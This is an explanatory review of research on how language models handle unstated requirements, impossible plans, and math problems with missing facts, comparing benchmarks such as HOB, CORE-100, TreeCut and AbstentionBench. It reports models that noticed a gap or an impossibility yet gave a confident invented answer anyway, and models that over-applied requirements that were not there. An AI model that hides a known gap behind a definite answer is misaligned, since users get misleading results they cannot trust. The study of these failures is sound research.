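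The gap between the two errands is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-4B it was almost 14 points at 10 metres, against an average of 10 points. The reported correlation between the curves is at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and scenario, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. Better evidence is that no model produced a flat curve, as it would have if it had recognised that the distance didn't matter.

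The other two scenarios were filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The tyre scenario is a weaker test because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the researchers use it elsewhere as an example of an action that will not work. In that scenario, the requirement had little effect on some models, with an average shift of only 0.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

These measurements also cover only a model's immediate answer, with no chain of thought. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that succeeded here, chose driving in only one of ten tries when Wunderlich asked for reasoning as well as a choice.

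### Five kinds of unstated requirement

To find out how common such failures are, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions, which they call the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. In 142 of them, something obvious, such as a short distance or a low price, favours one action and an unstated requirement rules it out. The requirements fall into five families:

- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
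- Capability: the proposed means cannot do the job, as when someone plans to carry a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: the action depends on a condition that does not hold.
- Scope: the place does not offer the service, as when someone wants a tyre repaired at a petrol station.
- Procedure: a necessary step or time slot is missing, because a shop is closed, for instance.

Fourteen models answered each question ten times. On average they were right 84.2% of the time on these 142 questions, but only 61.5% when the requirement was presence. Averages for the other four families ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on it. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading detail became weaker, which fits the results on distance.

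HOB also includes 141 rewrites in which the requirement no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card could reasonably walk. The models ranked quite differently on these rewrites. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9% when the requirement applied and 63.0% when it did not, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.6% and 87.2%. Claude leans towards the cautious action and GPT-OSS-120B towards the easy one, so Claude would score much higher on a test made up only of questions where the requirement applies.

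The rewrites differ too much from the originals to measure this well. The average difference is about ten words, so a change in the answer might come from something other than the missing requirement. Only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met the standard they later set for near-identical wording.

### Scoring pairs

A better test scores the two versions of a question together. Let C be the action that the unstated requirement calls for, such as driving. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses C in the active version, where the requirement applies, and pR the probability that it chooses C in the removed version, where an edit to one fact has taken the requirement away. A model that pays no attention to the requirement has no reason to treat the versions differently, so its pA and pR are equal, whether it always drives, always walks or tosses a coin. The score for such a model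 ought to be zero in each case, and subtraction makes it so:

S = pA − pR

Li, Zhang and colleagues call S "selectivity". It reaches 1 only if the model always chooses C when the requirement applies and never when it doesn't.

Two invented models show what the score on the active version conceals:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drives when the car must be there (pA) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Drives when the car need not be there (pR) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
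| Selectivity S | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average accuracy over both versions | 0.55 | 0.90 |

On the car-wash question alone, X scores ten points higher than Y. But X recommends driving almost regardless of the errand, while Y usually changes its answer when there is no longer a reason to drive.

The size of the error follows from the definitions. A model's accuracy is pA on the active version and 1 − pR on the removed version, so its average accuracy is (pA + 1 − pR)/2, which equals (1 + S)/2. Subtracting this from pA gives

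pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½[pR − (1 − pA)]

Inside the brackets, pR is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − pA is how often it misses one that is. Accuracy on the active version alone therefore overstates a model's average accuracy exactly when the model makes the first mistake more often than the second. For X, the excess is half of 0.85 − 0.05, or 0.40, which is the difference between its accuracy on the active version, 0.95, and its average, 0.55. Y's accuracy on the active version understates its average by 0.05.

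Selectivity weights the two mistakes equally, although one has worse consequences. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to a car wash to have the car cleaned means it doesn't get washed.

### Results on a hundred pairs

For their main test, CORE-100, the researchers kept only scenarios whose two versions differ by a tiny edit. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a person can carry a lamp. They drafted 141 scenarios with Claude's help and had people judge them. A scenario was included only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the best action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed these rules before they gave any scenario to a model. They then asked ten models to choose between two actions, seven times per version.

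| | pA | pR | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models wrongly applied a requirement more often than they missed one, so accuracy on the active versions overstated how well each one judged whether a requirement applied. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every active version correctly but ranked fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 chose the more demanding action in 31% of its answers to the removed versions, three times as often as the raters.

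The comparison with people is rough because the ratings that produced the human score were also used to select the scenarios, and scenarios that divided the raters were excluded. A new group of raters would probably score lower. Even so, the uncertainty ranges of the four best models include the raters' score. These four models therefore seem to have been about as selective as the raters, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly less so.

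The models still had trouble with the presence problem. On its 16 scenarios, they chose the right action 73% of the time in the active version, compared with 92% to nearly 100% in the other families. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every answer right. In one scenario, similar to Anna's errand, the models were asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted. On average, they chose driving only 46% of the time.

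A separate set of prompts stated the requirement outright, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. To control for the effect of adding any clause, the researchers compared these prompts with ones that added an irrelevant clause about the colour of the couch's cover. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with the relevant clause, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 12 points higher. Models that rarely missed the requirement gained little. Llama 4 Scout reached 97% when the requirement was stated, so it had mainly failed to supply the requirement, not to use it.

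### Prompts that seem to cure the failure

Since stating the requirement helps, prompting the model to state it for itself might also help. Jo tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts each, placing the car wash 100 metres away. The model never recommended driving when given the question alone, or when also told to act as an expert adviser. When asked to go through the situation, task, action and result before answering, it correctly chose driving 17 times. When instead given details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, it chose driving only 6 times.

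The model's written steps suggest why the four-step prompt worked. In all 17 successes the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must go, that requirement is part of the text it continues from, much as writing down the intermediate answer to a two-hop question reduces the question to ordinary recall.

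The effect depends heavily on the surrounding text. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the same prompt produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on the newer Sonnet 4.6. When Jo put the four steps inside a 60-line prompt from a working interview-coaching product, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before working through the steps. In one reply, the model recommended walking, then went through the four steps and correctly identified that the car had to be there.

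Jo asked only the version of the question in which driving is the right answer, so a prompt that merely biased the model towards driving would also have raised the score. The wording of the task step makes this explanation less likely, but a paired test would settle it. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran paired tests on three other prompts: one asked for step-by-step thinking, one for a list of the conditions necessary to reach the goal, and one, similar to Jo's task step, for the steps or resources that the goal requires.

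The prompt asking for necessary conditions raised the share of all 500 HOB questions that GPT-5.4 got right on every attempt from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the CORE-100 pairs, however, it raised pA by only 0.004 but pR by 0.049, so selectivity fell by 0.044. GPT-5.4 had room to improve, since it still missed about half of the active presence questions, but the prompt fixed almost none of these misses and made the model a little more likely to find obstacles where there were none.

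Across the three prompts and four models, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In that comparison, the prompt about steps and resources raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, lowered R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. R1's accuracy on the active versions hardly changed, so testing only those versions would have missed the drop.

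The tests show that a higher score on car-wash questions is poor evidence that a prompt has improved the model's judgement. They do not refute Jo, because Li, Zhang and colleagues used different wording and did not give these prompts to Claude Sonnet. They also do not establish why GPT-5.4 improved on one benchmark but not the other, since the two benchmarks differ in wording, answer format and scoring.

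Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. When the researchers told the grader, GPT-5.4, which requirement the scenario tested, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies in the sample correctly.

### Plans that cannot work

One of the two options in the car-wash question works, but in the 1,145 requests that Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, the whole plan is impossible. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and not supply a plan or figure that ignores it.

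Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Scores fell as the researchers added more numbers. Some models detected the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of requests, and it detected the problem and refused on 27.1%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but that the form of the request suppresses it. They chose cases in which four models had noticed the impossibility but complied anyway, and asked the same models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new replies were correct. This is good evidence about those cases, but the models had already shown there that they knew something was wrong. The test doesn't show what they knew in the many cases where they did the calculation without noting any problem.

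The scores also don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that a strong model had failed and reworded those it had handled correctly. They also report that short warnings in the prompt substantially raised two models' scores. The set contains no similar requests that do make sense, so we cannot tell how much of that gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to question any request.

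### Word problems and the real world

Mathematics teachers have long seen pupils calculate without considering the situation a problem describes. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Steve, who buys four 2.5-metre planks and wants to know how many one-metre planks he can saw from them. The planks total ten metres, but each yields only two one-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut, so the answer is eight. If Steve had four containers with 2.5 litres of water in each, he could fill ten one-litre bottles. The numbers are the same in both problems, so the solver has to know that leftover water can be combined to fill a bottle, while two offcuts don't make a whole plank.

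Another classic problem is to find the age of a ship's captain, given that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. In a French study published in 1980, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers, for example by adding them. Children may know the result is absurd and still give it, because they believe a school exercise requires a number.

Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies of language models on word problems and found that the most popular collections mostly contain standard problems, which can be solved by applying arithmetic to the given numbers. One of these collections, GSM8K, appeared in 146 of the studies. They also report that in two older collections, earlier AI models could answer 60% to 80% of the problems correctly even with the question deleted.

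Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, each answered 287 problems five times, and the 7,175 replies were graded by hand. The models did extremely well on the 213 standard problems. One model, o3, solved all of them correctly every time, including 20 from the international PISA tests for 15-year-olds, on which pupils had averaged 41%. On 39 classic problems designed to catch people who ignore the situation described, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80.0% for GPT-5.

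Results depended on the type of problem. On problems like Steve's planks, where the solver has to use knowledge of the world, o3 took the setting into account in 85% of its replies, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On problems that made no sense or lacked information, o3 still calculated an answer as if nothing were wrong 29% of the time. The models usually declined to give the captain's age but missed subtler faults. The researchers also drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a popular benchmark, and found that nine were faulty in this way. A model earned a mark on those nine by computing the expected number.

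Strohmaier and colleagues conclude from these results, and from how language models work, that models do not make sense of word problems. They argue that a model turns the text directly into an answer by predicting one token after another, instead of first picturing the situation and then turning it into mathematics, as a pupil is supposed to. In their view, the model uses the context only when the problem cannot be solved otherwise.

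Their data do not fit this account well. The planks problem has an easy wrong answer, ten, that ignores the context, yet o3 used the context in most replies to problems of that type. CORE-100 is even harder to reconcile with the account, because the two versions of a scenario look almost the same and differ in one practical fact, and the best models usually changed their answers accordingly. Token-by-token generation alone cannot explain the failures either, because all ten models generate text this way but their selectivity ranges from 0.410 to 0.876. The studies of latent reasoning also found that a model can internally identify an unnamed singer before naming his mother, which is more than matching a question to a familiar reply.

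Some of the evidence favours Strohmaier and colleagues. The researchers wrote new versions of the PISA problems in case the models had seen the originals, but they did not do this for the classic problems, which have been in print for decades. Some of the 80% may therefore come from memory. In the distance experiments, seven models also gave weight to a fact that should not have counted.

The instructions may also have contributed to the errors. Every request began by telling the model that it was solving a mathematical word problem, which encourages it to apply McCarthy's puzzle convention and assume that the given numbers are enough. Children who add sheep and goats to find an age are following the same convention, and their teachers do not conclude that they confuse animals with years. The scores cannot show whether a model's errors reflect a missing ability or a misplaced assumption,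 but they do show that models often calculate an answer without first checking the setting.

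## Noticing that a necessary fact is missing

A solver can't work out what Anna's tyres cost from common knowledge. When a problem leaves out a fact like this, more than one answer remains possible, and a good solver says so. To find out how often models do this, researchers need problems that certainly have no single answer. People rarely write such problems on purpose, so researchers take sound ones and remove a necessary fact.

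### Ways to break a problem

The simplest way to create a problem with a missing fact is to delete a premise. Fan and colleagues took GSM8K problems that contain two or three numerical facts and removed one at random from each. People then discarded any problems that could still be solved, which left 582. As the example of the wheels on Anna's cars shows, a problem can sometimes be solved without the deleted fact.

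Deleting more of a problem leaves less need to check that it has become unanswerable. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed everything before a problem's final question. Anna's errand would shrink to "What does she pay?" Nobody could answer that, but it is also much easier to notice that information is missing.

Another method is to swap questions between stories. Fan and colleagues did this with SVAMP, a set of elementary-school problems, and checked by hand that none of the 300 resulting problems could be answered. In one, Paco eats some of his salty and sweet cookies, and the question is how many pencils "she" has.

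Researchers can also introduce a contradiction. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of what remains and gives his daughter $700, leaving him with $800. If he instead donates three quarters of what remains after rent, he has only $500 before giving his daughter the $700, so the calculation gives minus $200. For their benchmark, UMP, a model wrote such variants following rules, a program discarded those worded too differently from the original, and people verified the others. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues also used a model to write the problems in FaultyMath, their benchmark of faulty mathematics.

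Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the subtlest edits, in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They had a model graph each problem's solution, showing which facts lead to which intermediate results, then removed a fact on the path to the answer or made it vague. In one original problem, a correct answer in a ten-question contest earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got seven right. The edited version says that answers add or subtract points but omits how many. Olivia could still have got seven right, but she could also have got three right if a correct answer earns 12 points and a wrong one loses 1.

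Tong and colleagues used this method to generate 120,000 training problems, too many to check by hand, so they used an automatic filter. The filter agreed with human experts on 93.0% of 556 trial problems, so some of the training problems probably do have a single answer. Three experts with graduate degrees verified each of the 274 problems in the team's benchmark, MPB.

### A gap that needs no checking

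Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, avoided the need for checkers by generating problems from scratch. The program builds each one as a tree of quantities:

1. It picks whole-number prices between 5 and 15 dollars at random. Say a burger costs 14, a scrambled egg 8, a BLT sandwich 11 and a pie 10.
2. It arranges the items in a tree. The root gives the price of the burger directly. The burger is linked to the egg and the pie, and the egg is linked to the sandwich.
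3. It turns each link into a true sentence about two prices. Three eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, three pies cost 12 less than three burgers, and a sandwich costs 13 less than three eggs.
4. It asks for the price of the sandwich. A solver can follow the path from the burger to the egg to the sandwich and get 11.
5. For the unanswerable version, it deletes one link on that path, such as the sentence about eggs and burgers.

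After the cut, the solver knows that the sandwich costs 3e − 13, where e is the price of an egg. If an egg costs 8, the sandwich costs 11, and if an egg costs 9, it costs 14. The solver can still work out the price of a pie, but that doesn't help find the price of the sandwich.

The cut always leaves more than one answer. Suppose it separates k items, including the one in the question, from the known price. A tree joins k items with k − 1 links, so there are k unknown prices but only k − 1 equations, and one price can vary freely. Each link multiplies both of its prices by a nonzero number, so changing one price changes all the others on that side, including the one in the question. If the change is small enough, all the prices remain positive. The method can also produce unlimited new problems that cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

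### UMWP and the models of 2023

*Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMWP, an early large benchmark of this kind that is now mainly of historical interest. Half of its 5,200 questions are sound problems from four existing collections, including GSM8K. For the other half, two people edited problems from these collections to make them unanswerable, and a question was accepted only if all three volunteers judged it unanswerable.

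In 32% of the unanswerable questions, a key fact is missing. In one, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric, and the solver must find their total without being given anyone's score. Another 49% contain a vague fact. In one of these, Jack gets "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the solver must find how many more he got after the morning than during it. This is also a missing-premise problem, because the answer is 13 − m, where m is the unstated number of morning emails. The remaining questions describe impossible situations, concern something the story never mentions, or end before anything is asked.

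Sun and colleagues tested 31 models and scored them by F1, a measure that combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a model's "unanswerable" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 85.2% when its instructions allowed for unanswerable questions, GPT-3.5 scored 81.5% and Claude 2 scored 78.1%. Five volunteers who answered a sample of 200 questions averaged 93.2%. Half the questions are unanswerable, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score 66.7%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The original GPT-3, at 46.4%, and the largest LLaMA-1 model, at 59.3%, scored lower than that.

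### Longer chains of facts

The TreeCut tests covered six models released in 2024 and early 2025. The prompt told them to say so if a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. Ouyang generated 500 unanswerable problems for each setting and counted how often each model gave a false answer. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3-mini. Depth is the number of links between the root of the tree and the item in the question.

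| Depth | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, with six examples | o3-mini, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 44.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 25.2% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 19.2% | 41.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 25.6% | 51.0% | 3.0% |

The highest failure rates, 64% for GPT-4o and 44% for o3-mini, occur at opposite ends of the table. GPT-4o did worse as the chain grew, as one would expect if it lost track of which prices it could work out. Arithmetic errors explain little of this decline, because at depth 8 GPT-4o solved 84% of the complete problems but recognised only 36% of those with a missing fact.

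o3-mini had the most trouble with the shortest problems, which mention only four items. From its replies, Ouyang concluded that it tended to recognise that a fact was missing but then made an unreasonable assumption to reach an answer. When the prompt included three answerable and three unanswerable problems with full solutions, o3-mini gave false answers only 2% to 4% of the time. The same examples did little for GPT-4o or the other four models. So o3-mini could apparently detect the gap and needed to learn that reporting it was an acceptable reply, whereas the other models often failed to detect it.

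The position of the gap also mattered. In problems of depth 8, GPT-4o gave a false answer more than 60% of the time when the cut was three to six links from the item in the question, and less than half the time when it was nearer either end. Irrelevant items and longer names, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice", also increased its errors. None of these changes affects whether a problem has an answer.

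### Long replies to broken problems

Fan and colleagues tested 12 models on four sets of incomplete problems. Two are the GSM8K problems with a number removed and the SVAMP problems with swapped questions. A third has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" For the fourth, they removed a necessary premise by hand from each of 58 competition problems in the MATH dataset. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model abstained in each reply.

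The models usually noticed a swapped question. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of them, o1 on 99.0% and DeepSeek R1 on 84.3%. The models differed much more on undefined variables, where o1 abstained 78% of the time, GPT-4o 70% and R1 only 6%. When asked only for the value of an undefined variable, a, R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

The two sets made by deleting a premise also include the original, complete problems for comparison. The table shows how often some of the models abstained on the incomplete versions and the average length of their replies to the GSM8K problems.

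| Model | Abstained, GSM8K | Abstained, MATH | Tokens, incomplete GSM8K | Tokens, complete GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 15.4% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.8% | 38.5% | 131 | 148 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 30.8% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 11.5% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 3.8% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

When a problem was missing a number, the three reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did for complete problems, while GPT-4o and Gemma, which are not reasoning models, wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues call this overthinking, and the longer replies did not come with better detection. R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o and abstained about a third as often. But o1 abstained more than any other model on the GSM8K problems, so a reasoning model need not be bad at noticing missing information.

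Much of the extra text consisted of guesses. R1's replies to incomplete problems contained an average of 44.7 words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might", compared with 4.3 for complete problems. The chains of thought repeatedly revisited the question and what the user might have meant.

R1 also expressed doubt early on. Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into steps and had GPT-4o identify any that questioned whether the problem could be solved. At least one step did so in 95.5% of R1's replies to the incomplete GSM8K problems, and the first such step came around step two on average. Yet R1 abstained in only 16.5% of its replies. The 95.5% figure would be more informative alongside the rate for complete problems, since a model might question those just as often. Even so, the figures suggest that R1 often suspected that information was missing, as o3-mini seems to have done in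 TreeCut, and answered anyway. The way developers train these models probably explains this.

GPT-4o abstained on complete GSM8K problems only 0.5% of the time, R1 0.2% and o3-mini 1.4%, so most of their abstentions on the incomplete versions were responses to the missing number. This is less true of Gemma's abstentions on the competition problems, because Gemma also abstained on 11.5% of the complete ones.

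### Why harder mathematics hides the gap

Every model in the table abstained less often on the competition problems than on the grade-school ones. The competition set is small, so a single problem changes a rate by almost two percentage points, but most of the drops are far larger.

One competition problem helps explain why. A school has 360 students, of whom 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry, and 15 take none of them. Calculus has 180 students, and chemistry has twice as many as physics. Seventy-five students take both calculus and chemistry, 75 take both physics and chemistry, and 30 take both physics and calculus. The question is how many take physics.

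To solve it, add the three class sizes, subtract the students counted twice, and add back those taking all three. If p students take physics and c take chemistry, then

180 + p + c − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15 = 345

so p + c = 330. Since c = 2p, the answer is 110.

If we remove the sentence saying that chemistry has twice as many students as physics, seven numbers remain and nothing in the wording looks incomplete. The equation still gives p + c = 330, but p could be anything from 90 to 195. A solver finds the gap only by setting up the equation and noticing that it has two unknowns. When Anna's price is missing, by contrast, a reader can see at once that there is nothing to multiply by. Detecting a gap in hard mathematics takes much of the skill needed to solve the complete problem, plus the habit of counting the unknowns.

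Ma and colleagues control for whether a model can solve the original problem by using a relative score, which counts only the flawed problems whose sound originals the model can solve. This score was close to the ordinary score for most models, so failure to solve the original explains few of the missed flaws. It also can't explain all of the drop on competition problems, because R1 solved 95% of the original MATH problems in Ma and colleagues' study but abstained on under 4% of Fan and colleagues' incomplete ones.

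Models don't always detect fewer flaws in harder problems. Several reasoning models spotted more flaws in Ma and colleagues' edited MATH problems than in their edited GSM8K problems. However, most of those flaws are contradictions or false assumptions, and results for these differ from results for missing facts.

### Whether reasoning models are worse

R1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Kirichenko and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in AbstentionBench, which contains over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions call for abstention for six reasons. Some lack a fact, as when a dog owner asks how much Prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others are ambiguous, rest on false premises, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern recent events.

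Researchers tested 20 models, including two reasoning models that could be compared with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output, and the other was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it, and they also did worse on the mathematics and science sets. When s1.1 could write longer chains of thought, up to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed flat on GSM8K problems without their context and fell on UMWP. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

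These results are somewhat noisy because a small model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also points out that AbstentionBench divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable, with no category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. A model that honestly declines such a question appears over-cautious.

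In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using a prompt that warned that the task might lack information. Most of the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while all the reasoning versions were better at answering. Two independent groups have therefore found that abstention gets worse when developers turn an ordinary open model into a reasoning model.

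Results on the UMP benchmark appear to contradict this. Ma and colleagues tested 19 models on its 1,129 flawed problems, each paired with the sound original. A reply earned full marks for identifying and explaining the flaw and half marks for a vague or partial diagnosis. Two reasoning models scored highest, Grok 3 with 0.891 and DeepSeek R1 with 0.815, while GPT-4o scored 0.607. Models specialised in mathematics did worst. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 89% of the original problems but scored 0.267 on the flawed ones.

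The likely explanation is the kind of flaw. Only 8.1% of UMP's problems lack information, while 40.9% contain inconsistent conditions and 38.4% an incorrect assumption. A contradiction tends to surface during the calculation, as when Zaid ends up with minus $200, and a model that rechecks its work has a good chance of noticing it. But if a solver invents a missing fact, such as the price of the tyres, the rest of the calculation is consistent, and rechecking the arithmetic will confirm the result. Separate scores for each type of flaw would test this explanation.

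### GPT-5 on subtler gaps

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Tong and colleagues tested it and ten other model configurations on MPB. They scored each response 0 if it invented the missing fact without saying so, 25 if it answered with a stated assumption, 50 if it abstained, 75 if it gave a formula in terms of the unknown, and 100 if it asked for the missing fact. GPT-5 averaged 20.1, and no other configuration averaged above 12.4.

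GPT-5's average of 20.1 means that at most about 40% of its replies can have scored 50 or more, since 40% of replies at 50 would already bring the average to 20. GPT-5 therefore gave a definite answer to at least about 60% of the problems, with or without admitting that it had assumed something. GPT-5 was also the judge, but human experts agreed with about 98% of its verdicts on a sample of its own replies.

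Some of these answers were arguably reasonable. In one original problem, [n] means the sum of the factors of n, for every positive whole number n, and the task is to find 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12, and those of 12 add up to 28. The edited version defines [n] only for n below 10, and 28 counts as a wrong answer. Strictly speaking, [11] is now undefined, but many careful people would assume that the definition extends to larger numbers, since the question makes no sense otherwise, just as readers assume that each of Natalia's friends bought one clip. Tong and colleagues selected problems with subtle flaws, so some of the problems may measure how literally a model reads rather than whether it notices a gap.

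### How people do

People also answer questions that have no answer, as the French schoolchildren did with the captain's age. Adults do much better when they know that some questions have no answer, and the volunteers scored 93.2% on UMWP.

Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 adults online and analysed the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw an example of each kind of question, then answered six questions from a pool of 24. Half were grade-school mathematics, some with a value removed, and half were common-sense questions. Participants first pressed a button marked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed the answer or said what was missing.

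Human participants identified unanswerable questions well above chance, though in mathematics they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants, and their chains of thought were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Up to about a quarter of the chain was enough to establish that something was missing, but the models kept writing.

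The comparison favours people somewhat, because the button reminded them on every question that they could abstain, whereas the models had a general warning in the prompt and wrote free replies. People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. Someone asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country, which is a sensible guess about what the question means. Models more often estimated the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students for a campus, and then calculated with it.

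### The models of late 2026

All the rates in this section come from GPT-5 or older models, or from small open ones, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would invent a missing fact. Some older rates are probably too pessimistic for current models, because Huang and colleagues found current models reliable on grade-school equations with quantities removed. But getting better at solving problems does not guarantee getting better at noticing missing facts. In TreeCut, o3-mini solved all 400 answerable problems and still gave false answers to between a fifth and almost half of the unanswerable ones.

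*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, although it concerns physical limits and not missing facts. It reports an October 2026 test of models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On two calculation tasks, all three came within 0.04% of the correct value in every run. As the title indicates, models that could calculate a value did not necessarily reject a case that should have no answer.

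## Why models answer anyway, and training that changes it

When a model gives a definite answer to an incomplete problem, it has either missed the gap or noticed it and answered anyway. DeepSeek R1 often seemed to notice the gaps in Fan and colleagues' problems and answer anyway. A model that misses gaps needs to learn to find them, while a model that already notices them needs to learn to act on what it has found.

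### From noticing to abstaining

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately by giving models incomplete questions and calculating two rates. The detection rate is the share of replies in which the model explicitly recognises, in its chain of thought, that something is missing or ambiguous. The abstention rate is the share in which the model declines to commit to a final answer. Dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate gives the proportion of noticed gaps that led to abstention. This works because the abstaining replies are a subset of the detecting ones. Five annotators checked 200 abstaining replies, and in all 200 the model had identified the missing condition.

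Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, identified 52.9% of the questions as incomplete but abstained on 21.1%, so it answered about 60% of the questions it had identified as incomplete. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output behaved similarly, identifying 45.3% as incomplete and abstaining on 18.6%.

The researchers then trained both models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, rewarding them for abstaining on the incomplete ones. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's abstention rate rose to 63.6%. The paper gives its detection rate after this training as 77.8% in the text but 69.4% in the results table. Depending on which figure is right, the model still answered 18% or 8% of the questions it had detected as incomplete.

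*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University, reports the same mismatch in five smaller reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models 1,000 competition problems that another AI model had edited to make unanswerable. They told the models not to make extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was lacking. The models gave that reply on 18% to 52% of the problems and invented an answer on 17% to 29%. On the rest, they were still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit.

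To test whether the models could have abstained earlier, the researchers interrupted the failed attempts, for instance wherever the chain of thought said "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly answered "I don't know" at least once in 53% to 85% of the attempts that had run out of tokens, and in 19% to 47% of those that had ended in an invented answer. But one abstention among many interruptions is weak evidence that a model had settled on that answer. On average, the models abstained at only 6% to 37% of the stopping points in failed attempts, compared with 70% to 87% in successful ones.

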